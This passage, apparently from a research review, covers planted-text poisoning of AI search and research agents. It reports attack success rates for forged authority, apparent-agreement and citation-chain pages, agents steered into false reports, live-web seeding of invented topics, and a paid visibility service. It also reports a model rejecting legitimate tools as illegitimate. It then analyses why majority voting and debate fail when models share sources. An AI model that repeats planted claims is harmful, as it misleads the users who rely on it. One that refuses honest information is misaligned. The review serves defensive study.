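| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

"Forged authority" is one page that imitates a credible institution or expert. "Apparent agreement" is three different kinds of page, such as a review, a forum thread and a news item, that recommend the same brand without referring to each other. In a citation chain, a review cites a supposed authority and a forum post cites both.

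The other three attacks rarely worked. Instructions hidden from human readers but visible to the model succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, snippets making a claim absent from the page in 1.2%, and hidden false statements in 2.4%. Gemini 3 Flash followed hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases but adopted false statements hidden the same way in 18.2%. These models have evidently learned to ignore at least simple commands in web pages, but that training does not extend to false evidence. David C's warning about reworded instructions still applies, since Chen and colleagues did not search for the most effective wording.

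Subject mattered as well. Averaged over all models, the citation chain succeeded in 66% of consumer-technology cases and 18% of finance cases.

The models with the lowest rates reached them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged some results as apparently coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied more on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches. Some of its later queries went to live search, which never returned planted pages, so the test may make a model that keeps searching look more resistant than it is.

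The software around a model can also change how often attacks succeed. When the researchers ran three of the models in the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the overall attack success rate fell for DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of attacks using forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points. A defensive prompt lowered the rates for these three models, but not to zero.

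Models that resist planted text on product questions may not resist it on other tasks. In a smaller experiment, users asked which "skill", an installable add-on, they should give an agent for jobs such as handling payroll or booking travel. Three planted pages agreed on a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never recommended an invented brand, accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it, but in eight of 10 related cases without planted text, it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as illegitimate, although both exist. A model can therefore avoid planted text partly by rejecting honest information, which an attack success rate does not measure.

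These rates also exclude answers that moved only part of the way toward the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues had a language model score how close each answer came to that goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among citation-chain attacks that failed, 15.0% still moved the score by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer to clean results. The scoring model, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdicts on a sample.

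### Three sources, or one source three times

Forged authority used one planted page and apparent agreement used three, so we cannot tell from the averages alone whether the number of pages or their variety made the difference. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Flash by planting one, two or three pages. With apparently independent pages, the success rate rose from 39% to 55% and then to 77%. The citation chain followed the same pattern. With one, two or three copies of a single institutional page, the success rate stayed roughly flat.

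The position of the planted pages mattered less. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77% of cases at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With 44 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Three copies of one page recommending an invented hotel would add little to the effect of a single copy. A guidebook review, a forum thread and a news item that each praise the hotel would add much more, even if one person had written all three, because they look like separate sources and the model has little evidence of their common origin.

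This result comes from one model, the most vulnerable of the thirteen. The comparison is also slightly confounded, because the repeated page imitated an institution while the varied pages came from several kinds of site. Repeating one of the varied pages would have isolated the effect better. The result is somewhat at odds with the success of rephrased documents in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, though a rephrased text can pass for a new source more easily than an exact copy can.

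### When planted pages steer the next search

SearchGEO scores a single recommendation. A research agent also uses what it has just read to decide what to look up next, so a planted page can affect the direction of a whole report. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in gpt-researcher, an open research system, with three OpenAI models that were already old by then (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini). For each of 25 questions, they wrote five documents that argued step by step for a false or slanted conclusion. If the agent read one of them early, it might add a subtask on the same theme, and the search for that subtask would favour the other planted documents.

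They measured the damage as a weighted share of the report's claims:

severity = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c).

The sums run over 30 claims taken from the report. The value infected(c) is 1 if claim c matches one in the planted documents and 0 otherwise. The weight w(c) ranges from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. For example, a report with one factual and one framing claim would score 8/12, or 67%, if only the framing claim matched. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and some matches may involve uncontroversial background that an uninfected report would also contain.

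The average score was 26.4% when five planted documents competed against real web results. It ranged from 14.2% for comparisons of methods to 35.1% for questions about future trends. Isolated documents had little effect, and the score rose as more of the set was added. This resembles SearchGEO's result for distinct sources, but here the rise could also have come from completing the argument, because the smaller sets contained only its first few documents and the fifth stated its conclusion.

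Letting the agent research in more rounds did not steadily raise or lower the score, which stayed between 13% and 16% with three planted documents. In short investigations the false material appeared mainly as a slant on the topic, while in longer ones more of it was stated as fact. Pan and colleagues conclude that repeated summarising removes the signs of where a claim came from, which makes false material harder for a reader to notice.

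### Invented topics on the live web

All these experiments used simulated or intercepted search. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead published their material on real websites and checked which of ten AI search tools picked it up: ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok, Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

In March 2026, researchers first recorded which sites AI search tools cite. Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from 20 sites, DeepSeek took 20.5%, and the other tools fell in between. For each tool, six to ten of the ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish something.

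The following month they posted 27 articles, nine each on a made-up concept that appeared nowhere else on the web, an opinion about a subject people already discussed, and a made-up product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers. The researchers checked beforehand that none of the tools already produced these details, so any that later appeared in an answer had almost certainly come from the articles.

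| Topic | Tools that cited an article within seven days | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns cover only tools that had cited an article on the topic, and only answers from the day of the first citation onwards. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic. Perplexity cited articles on the made-up concept but repeated none of their details in 35 answers.

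Most tools therefore cited a false account when no other account existed. The articles had much less effect where the topic had already been discussed. The made-up product was unknown before the test too, but a question about what to buy also brings up real products, which may explain why the articles about it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the three topics differed in several ways. They also counted only whether a detail appeared in an answer, not whether the answer endorsed it.

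A repeat with ten more invented topics gave somewhat stronger results. With three articles on each, nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one tool, and 28.8% of 2,100 answers repeated a planted detail.

The choice of website made a large difference. In five matched comparisons about little-known places, an article on a site that AI search often cites always appeared before its counterpart on a site it rarely cites. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, 20 articles were needed for any visible effect. Forty articles on a self-hosted blog had none within a week. Attackers on the open web therefore face an obstacle that the corpus-poisoning studies leave out, although popular sites with open registration reduce it considerably.

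After the eleventh day, the researchers deleted the 27 original articles. Citations fell but did not stop, and Doubao was still citing deleted pages when the measurements ended four days later. Unlike the library, which can refresh its own index, a website owner cannot control an outside search tool's stored copies.

Liu and colleagues also paid $14 to a company that sells visibility in AI answers. The company published 13 posts about an invented research technique in under half an hour. About an hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. Liu and colleagues present this as a single traced case and do not estimate a success rate from it.

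NDTV reports a similar experiment in medicine. A researcher named Thunstrom invented an eye condition and called it "bixonimania", a name any doctor should recognise as wrong because "mania" is a psychiatric term. Gemini's answer attributed the condition to blue light, Perplexity's gave its prevalence, and ChatGPT's listed its symptoms. The answers alone don't show whether the chatbots found the false material through search or learned it in training, so the case is weaker evidence about retrieval than the work of Liu and colleagues.

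### Abuse outside the experiments

There is less evidence of people actually planting text for AI search, and much of it comes from parties with a stake in it. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertise services to raise a client's visibility in AI answers, three of which offered to place content across several public platforms. The researchers did not verify the results that the companies claim. One of the 13, Profound, is also the source of a widely quoted finding, used by Zhang and colleagues, that Reddit is the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

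After an early version of the Cornell Tech study appeared, moderators of several online communities reported that people had posted material there to manipulate AI answers. One of these communities, a forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation in response, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran their supplement questions. The reports establish that people are trying to manipulate AI answers, but not whether any answer changed.

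The clearest documented success of planted text is a hoax from June 2026, when the AI answers of the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026) reported the error on 25 June in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. In the false story, Trump caught rabies from Vice President J.D. Vance, who had supposedly also died of it. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose stated aim is to get misinformation into AI models, had been spreading the story. Dellinger blames both this coordinated effort and the AI's poor synthesis of several sources.

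DuckDuckGo's AI search tool and chatbot use models from other companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In SearchGEO, attacks on these three succeeded in 12.5%, 6.4% and 0.8% of cases, respectively. Whichever model wrote the answer about Trump, these rates are a poor guide to breaking news, because they were measured on product recommendations and a model answering about breaking news has only the documents to rely on.

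AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a planted post that gave the vice president's age as 205 and said that his bite was supposed to confer superpowers. DuckDuckGo's answer left out these absurdities and kept only the death, the date and the cause. By August the error appeared to have been corrected.

Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the forum because the forum is "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading under Reddit's rules. A person who opens the forum can tell from its name and other posts that the claim is a joke, but DuckDuckGo's summary repeated the claim without either.

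## Why a majority vote can fail when the voters share sources

A search tool could guard against a hoax like the one about Trump by asking several models each question and publishing the majority answer. If one model repeats the false story and two reject it, the reader gets the truth. The mathematical case for such a vote dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied how often a jury reaches the correct verdict. His theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters make their errors independently. A planted passage that every voter reads can break both assumptions.

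### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that learning whether one voter is right tells us nothing about the others. If an odd number N of voters meets both conditions, the majority is right with probability

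Σ (N choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than N/2,

where j is the number of voters who are right. This probability rises with N and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, three voters 65%, nine voters 73% and 101 voters about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin with a slight bias towards the truth, and a long run of tosses nearly always reveals the bias.

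When p is below one half, the majority is, by the same formula, less likely to be right than a single voter. If nine independent voters are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right only 10% of the time.

Keeping voters apart does not make their votes independent. Two jurors who never speak may still have heard the same witness, and if the witness lied, both are likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence among the common causes that make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. Three models that read the same three chunks are in the same position as those jurors, even if they never see one another's answers.

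### One search or several

Suppose the library in Orrin Bay asks several models whether the lighthouse opened in 1887 or in 1902. Each model is right 90% of the time when its documents are clean and 30% of the time when they include the edited wiki page, and the search returns that page 30% of the time. These figures are invented but not extreme. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, one planted text among five produced the attacker's answer about half the time, and later attacks did better. A single model is right with probability

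0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

Now let three models each run their own search, and assume that whether one search returns the wiki page has no bearing on the others. Condorcet's assumptions then hold with p = 0.72. The majority is right if all three models are right or exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.3732 + 0.4355 = 0.8087.

If the library instead searches once and gives all three models the same chunks, either all of them are exposed or none are. The two cases need separate sums:

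- without the wiki page: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972
- with the wiki page: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216
- overall: 0.7 × 0.972 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.6804 + 0.0648 = 0.7452

The same method gives the results for larger panels.

| Number of models | Separate, independent searches | One shared search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.745 |
| 9 | 0.924 | 0.729 |
| 13 | 0.956 | 0.719 |
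| Very many | 1.000 | 0.700 |

With a shared search, three models do slightly better than one because the vote corrects some of the ordinary errors that models make with clean documents. Few of those errors remain with three models, so going to nine raises the score with clean documents only from 0.972 to 0.999, while the score with the wiki page drops from 0.216 to 0.099. At thirteen models the panel is less reliable than a single model. A very large panel is right whenever the search missed the wiki page and wrong whenever the search found the page, so its overall score is 0.70.

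Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In Condorcet's model the votes depend directly on the facts, whereas in theirs the votes depend only on a body of evidence that the facts produce. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret this evidence as an ideal observer would. A large jury's majority therefore almost certainly reaches the ideal interpretation, but that interpretation is wrong if, say, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Earlier models of dependent jurors had mostly found that dependence slows the approach to certainty, but in this model shared evidence prevents the jury from approaching certainty at all if that evidence may be misleading.

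Treating the two kinds of search separately does not make Condorcet's theorem apply to the searches that returned the wiki page. Within that group, the models in this example err independently, but each is right only 30% of the time, and the theorem assumes that voters do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. Holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that some of those circumstances mislead most voters.

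The example favours voting in two ways. First, it treats exposure as random, but an attacker who targets one question may get the planted page into the results nearly every time somebody asks it. Every model is then exposed, even with separate searches, and the score falls from 0.30 for one model to 0.216 for three and 0.099 for nine. Second, it assumes that separate searches are fully independent, but Zhang and colleagues found that different research systems kept retrieving some of the same pages. If nine models in effect shared one search half the time and searched independently otherwise, they would score about 0.83, halfway between the two columns.

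### The effective number of votes

Statisticians measure this loss of independence with the correlation between votes. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if voter i is right and 0 if voter i is wrong. Each of the N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' values of X. It is 0 if the voters are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The mean vote X̄ is the share of voters who are right, and its variance is

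Var(X̄) = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for the variance of the average vote. The variance of the sum of the votes is the total of N variances, each equal to p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing this total by N² gives the formula.

Suppose each of N voters is right with probability p, and any two votes have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks towards zero as voters join. The share then settles close to p, so the majority is right as long as p exceeds one half. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many voters there are. Adding agents is therefore not enough to guarantee a more reliable majority, as Yang, Li and colleagues note in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority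 Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026).

A second formula expresses the same loss as a number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of voters (N above) and φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors (ρ above). The result is the number of independent voters whose mean vote would have the same variance. It equals k when φ = 0, falls to 1 when φ = 1, and never exceeds 1/φ.

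In the library's case, the votes are correlated because the models share a search. With probability 0.7, the search leaves every model with a 0.9 chance of being right, and otherwise each has a 0.3 chance. The covariance of two votes is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.0756. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 gives a correlation of ρ = 0.375. Nine models therefore count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.375) = 2.25 independent votes, and no number of models would count as more than 2.7.

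The effective number describes how much the votes overlap, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with agents that sometimes all copy one common answer and otherwise vote independently. Suppose nine models copy a common answer 37.5% of the time, and that answer is right 72% of the time. Each model is still right 72% of the time, the correlation is still 0.375 and the nine still count as 2.25 votes. Yet the majority is right with probability

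0.375 × 0.72 + 0.625 × 0.924 = 0.847,

compared with 0.729 for the library's shared search. The copied answer is usually right, while the wiki page makes most of the models wrong at once.

A common shortcut does not account for this difference. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a majority's accuracy from p and the effective number of votes by assuming that the count of correct votes follows a bell curve. For the library's shared search, this method would give about 0.77 with nine models and 0.79 with an unlimited number. The true figures are 0.73 and 0.70, so accuracy falls as models are added, while the estimate rises.

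### Shared mistakes without planted text

Real models given the same documents make correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies and nobody has planted any text. The analysis so far has assumed that these errors are independent.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose between two hypotheses, and on RewardBench they chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each test had 1,000 items. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had given.

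| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel scored 0.2 percentage points higher than its best member on MNLI, which is within the noise, and scored lower than its best member on the other three datasets.

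Mixing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Kohli also tried established ways of weighting the votes, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, and the effective number fell to 1.94.

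The models tend to make the same errors even on items where people mostly agree about the answer. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli found that the nine models were worth only 2.67 effective votes, slightly more than on the full set. The comparison with the best single model is harsh on the panel, because a user would need the correct answers to know which model is best. On MNLI the nine models averaged 67.5%, so a user who picked one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel.

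Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found the same tendency in a much larger set of models, most of them now old. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them, which limits what a panel of the best models can gain from voting.

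Newer models behave similarly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, without access to documents or the web. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions. That beat 11 of the 15 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%, and at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The models averaged about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have scored around 98%.

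Separate runs can produce nearly identical votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined sets of three language-model calls that each produced a trading signal. Their correlation was 0.96, so the three calls amounted to 1.03 effective votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent calls with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

These results are another reason the library's numbers are too optimistic. Even with separate searches, nine real models would share some errors on clean documents, so they would probably fall short of 0.924. None of the studies planted any passages, so they do not establish that models also tend to accept the same planted ones.

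### When a vote helps

A vote works well against planted text that reaches only a minority. With three models, the library's example gives the following chances of a correct majority:

| Models exposed to the wiki page | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.972 |
| One | 0.864 |
| Two | 0.468 |
| Three | 0.216 |

With one model exposed, the majority is right if both unexposed models are right (0.81), or if only one of them is right and the exposed model is too (0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054). Accuracy drops most between one exposed model and two, when the exposed models become the majority. Weighting the four rows by how often each occurs with independent searches gives the 0.809 found earlier. A system can also limit exposure deliberately by having each model run read a different document.

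Voting can help even when every model reads the passage, provided that most of them resist it. Suppose a model with the wiki page in its context window is right 60% of the time instead of 30%. A single model is then right 81% of the time overall, while three models with a shared search are right 87.5% of the time and nine are right 91.9% of the time. In general, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a growing panel's chance of error approaches the chance that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below 50%. If correlation never pushes accuracy that low, the panel still approaches perfect accuracy, but more slowly.

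Exposed models may differ in how well they resist planted text. If all three models in a panel are exposed, but two are still right 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time, the majority vote is right 86.4% of the time, the same as when only one model is exposed. Such panels are plausible, since attack success rates in SearchGEO ranged from 0% to 31% across models. But an operator who knew which model was most resistant could use that one alone.

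How much a majority vote helps also depends on the balance between ordinary errors and shared ones. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the results for nine voters who normally err 20% of the time, but err 80% of the time in the 10% of cases where they share bad evidence. A single voter is wrong in 26% of all cases and the majority in 11.57%. Voting helps here because it removes most of the ordinary errors, which outnumber the shared ones. Adding more voters cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10%, because most voters err when they share bad evidence.

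All these calculations assume two possible answers. If a question has many, ordinary mistakes may scatter among them, and the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. A planted passage reduces this advantage because it directs the errors to one answer, such as 1902. *SMSR* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memory, describes a further problem with free-text answers, a "consistent minority effect" in votes that count identical strings. The runs that read the planted text all repeat one specific claim, while the clean runs word the same answer differently and split their votes, so a minority of exposed runs can win. Comparing the verdicts instead of the exact wording cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8%.

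A vote also discards correct answers that only a minority of the panel gives. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different vendors answer 1,754 questions, with two rounds of discussion before the vote. In 686 cases the models split two to one, and in 175 of these the outvoted model was right. The vote scored 74.3%, and a perfect judge choosing among the final answers would have scored 84.3%.

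### Unanimous and wrong

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. An operator who trusts the panel only when all its members agree will therefore still accept an answer that they all get wrong.

Shared sources make unanimity both more common and less reliable. When the library's three models search separately, they agree 40% of the time, and about one unanimous answer in 18 is wrong. When they share a search, they agree 62% of the time, and one unanimous answer in six is wrong. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if the models were independent. Dietrich and List deduced that if the evidence in court is misleading often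 enough, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Some disagreement is normal among accurate, independent advisers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost certainly right. If a panel disagrees much less than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members may share a source of error, though easy questions also produce agreement.

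This affects which verdicts are most worth checking. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, a verifier with a 2% error rate can replace the majority's answer in about a quarter of cases. When bad evidence misleads 80% of the voters, checking the closest votes lowers the overall error to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking at random. When it misleads 90% of them, checking the closest votes is worse than checking at random, with an error of 9.98% compared with 9.41%. About 24% of unanimous verdicts are then wrong, and the best policy is to check those first, which lowers the error to 6.73%.

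These gains depend on a verifier that the bad evidence does not mislead. Krishnamaneni and Kurni also considered a verifier that is always wrong when the voters share bad evidence that misleads 80% of them. Checking every case with this verifier gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% of the unchecked vote.

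## What debate between agents adds to a vote

Unlike the models in the voting examples above, models in a debate see one another's answers. A model that has read the newspaper could therefore correct one that has read only the edited wiki page, but the false date could also spread to a model that never retrieved the page. In June 2026 Becker and colleagues published experiments that measure which effect is stronger.

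### Matching the exposure

The 1,142 questions came from three published collections. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two options fits a blank in a sentence, in ETHICS to judge whether most people would find an action ethical, and in Complex Web Questions (CWQ) to find facts that take several steps to work out. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false statement pointing to a wrong answer and then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, propaganda and satire, for 10,278 passages in all.

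Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, three open-weight models dating from late 2024 to early 2026, answered the questions. When a single agent read a false passage about the question, its accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant or empty passages of similar length lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, with one exception, so the harm came mainly from relevant false content. The style of the passage changed the odds of an error by at most a third.

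For the debates, the researchers kept only passages that two judging models both classified as supporting a wrong answer, which left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. On ETHICS and WinoGrande, these passages misled a single agent three to seven times as much as the rejected ones did. The debates therefore tested unusually effective misinformation.

In each debate, three agents, all copies of one model, spoke in a fixed order, and each could agree with the current answer or propose a better one. The researchers chose at random which of the three received the passage. After the third turn, the agents voted on their final answers. A tie led to another turn, and a debate still tied after the fifth turn counted as wrong.

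The researchers compared each debate with a vote that had the same number of exposed members. In the library's example, a single exposed model is right 30% of the time and a majority of three with one exposed member 86%, so a debate that also scored 86% would owe its whole gain to the two models that never saw the page. Becker and colleagues therefore defined the effect of debate at each level of exposure as

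effect(k) = accuracy of a debate with k exposed agents − accuracy of a vote with k exposed samples.

Even with matched exposure, scoring can distort the comparison. On 23–58% of the CWQ questions, no two of the three samples in the vote had exactly the same wording, so the researchers used the first sample's answer. If they had counted these cases as errors, the effect of debate for Llama with no false passage would have been +0.11 instead of −0.02.

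### Gains when most agents are exposed

The table shows the effect of debate when the agents vote at the end. A dagger marks results that stay significant after correction for the study's 72 comparisons.

| Model and task | None exposed | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, CWQ | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3, ETHICS | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.21† | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3, WinoGrande | −0.02 | −0.08† | −0.07 | −0.07 |
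| GLM-4.7-Flash, CWQ | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.19† | +0.18† |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, ETHICS | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.21† | +0.24† |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, WinoGrande | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.14† | +0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b, CWQ | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.11† |
| gpt-oss-120b, ETHICS | +0.02 | −0.12† | +0.14 | +0.13† |
| gpt-oss-120b, WinoGrande | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.12† | +0.10† |

With one exposed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ETHICS it was worse for all three models. With two or three exposed agents, debate did better than the vote in 15 of 18 cases, by up to 0.24. On WinoGrande, only Llama's debates did worse than the vote at every level of exposure.

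Debate thus helped most where voting fails, but it repaired only part of the damage. When all three agents had read the passage, the debate still scored 0.16–0.45 below a single sample that had not read it, for every model and task. Keeping the passage away from one agent therefore worked better than having three exposed agents discuss it, and it used fewer tokens. A debate used 10,000–50,000 tokens per question, while even the three-sample vote used only 900–4,800.

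### Who speaks last

When an unexposed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if the peer had been exposed than if it had not. After the first turn, it was usually less likely to adopt an exposed peer's answer, partly because an unexposed agent that disagrees tends to be right. But exposed agents disagreed with 50–93% of their peers, compared with 7–39% for unexposed agents, so the others had many more opportunities to switch to the false answer.

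Speaking order had a large effect. Agents that disagreed with the exposed agent adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last in the turn, and in 0–17% when it spoke first. One likely reason is that the next turn begins from the last speaker's draft. In an earlier set of debates, the exposed agent always spoke last, and with two of the three models it appeared very persuasive on CWQ. This advantage disappeared when the researchers randomised its position.

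The order matters even more in the consensus version of the debate, where the last speaker's answer becomes the group's. With one exposed agent, consensus scored 0.06–0.13 lower than voting on ETHICS for every model and on WinoGrande for gpt-oss-120b, mainly because the exposed agent sometimes spoke last. With all three exposed, consensus scored about the same as voting or up to 0.09 higher. Becker and colleagues advise choosing between consensus and voting based on the expected share of misinformed agents. The library would seldom know that share, because it would first have to know which pages were false.

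Debate also rarely corrected the exposed agents. In WinoGrande debates with five agents, only 10–36% of the exposed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Where an unexposed majority won, it was mostly by outvoting the exposed agents.

The researchers also added a verifier, an agent that read the discussion and listed unsupported claims before the vote. In debates with one exposed agent, it changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 0.07 for Llama and 0.08 for GLM. Becker and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. A one-sentence warning that agents saw in the prompt from the start did recover part of the loss. The verifier's lack of documents may also have contributed. It could judge claims only against the question and its own knowledge, which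 came from the same model as the debaters'.

### Why discussion alone may change nothing

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears among its own and its neighbours' answers.

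Let A be the agent's total weight, p its chance of giving the correct answer and n the number of neighbours. If the neighbours' average chance of being right is also p, they give np correct answers on average. The agent's expected chance in the next round is then

(Ap + np)/(A + n) = p.

Suppose each of the library's three models starts with a weight of 6 on 1887 and 4 on 1902, so p is 0.6. If all three answer 1887, p rises to 9/13, or 0.69. If all three answer 1902, it falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Averaged over every possible outcome, it stays at 0.6. This makes p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

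The theorem assumes that an agent's neighbours believe, on average, what the agent believes, which is not the case when an exposed agent is among unexposed ones. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a collective belief, which also stays constant in expectation, and this extension helps to interpret the experiments by Becker and colleagues. Suppose that debate only brings the library's three models to their average chance of being right. With one exposed, that average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7. A vote after the debate would then be right 78% of the time if the models still erred independently and 70% if they all gave the same answer, compared with 86% for a vote without debate. With two exposed, the average is 0.5, and debate improves the vote slightly, from 47% to 50%. With all three exposed, debate raises it from 22% to at most 30%.

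So an exchange can hurt the vote when one agent is exposed and help it when most are, even if no agent can tell truth from falsehood. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern. Mixing alone adds at most 0.08 in this example, but some of the measured gains were two or three times as large, so the agents probably also recognised some correct answers.

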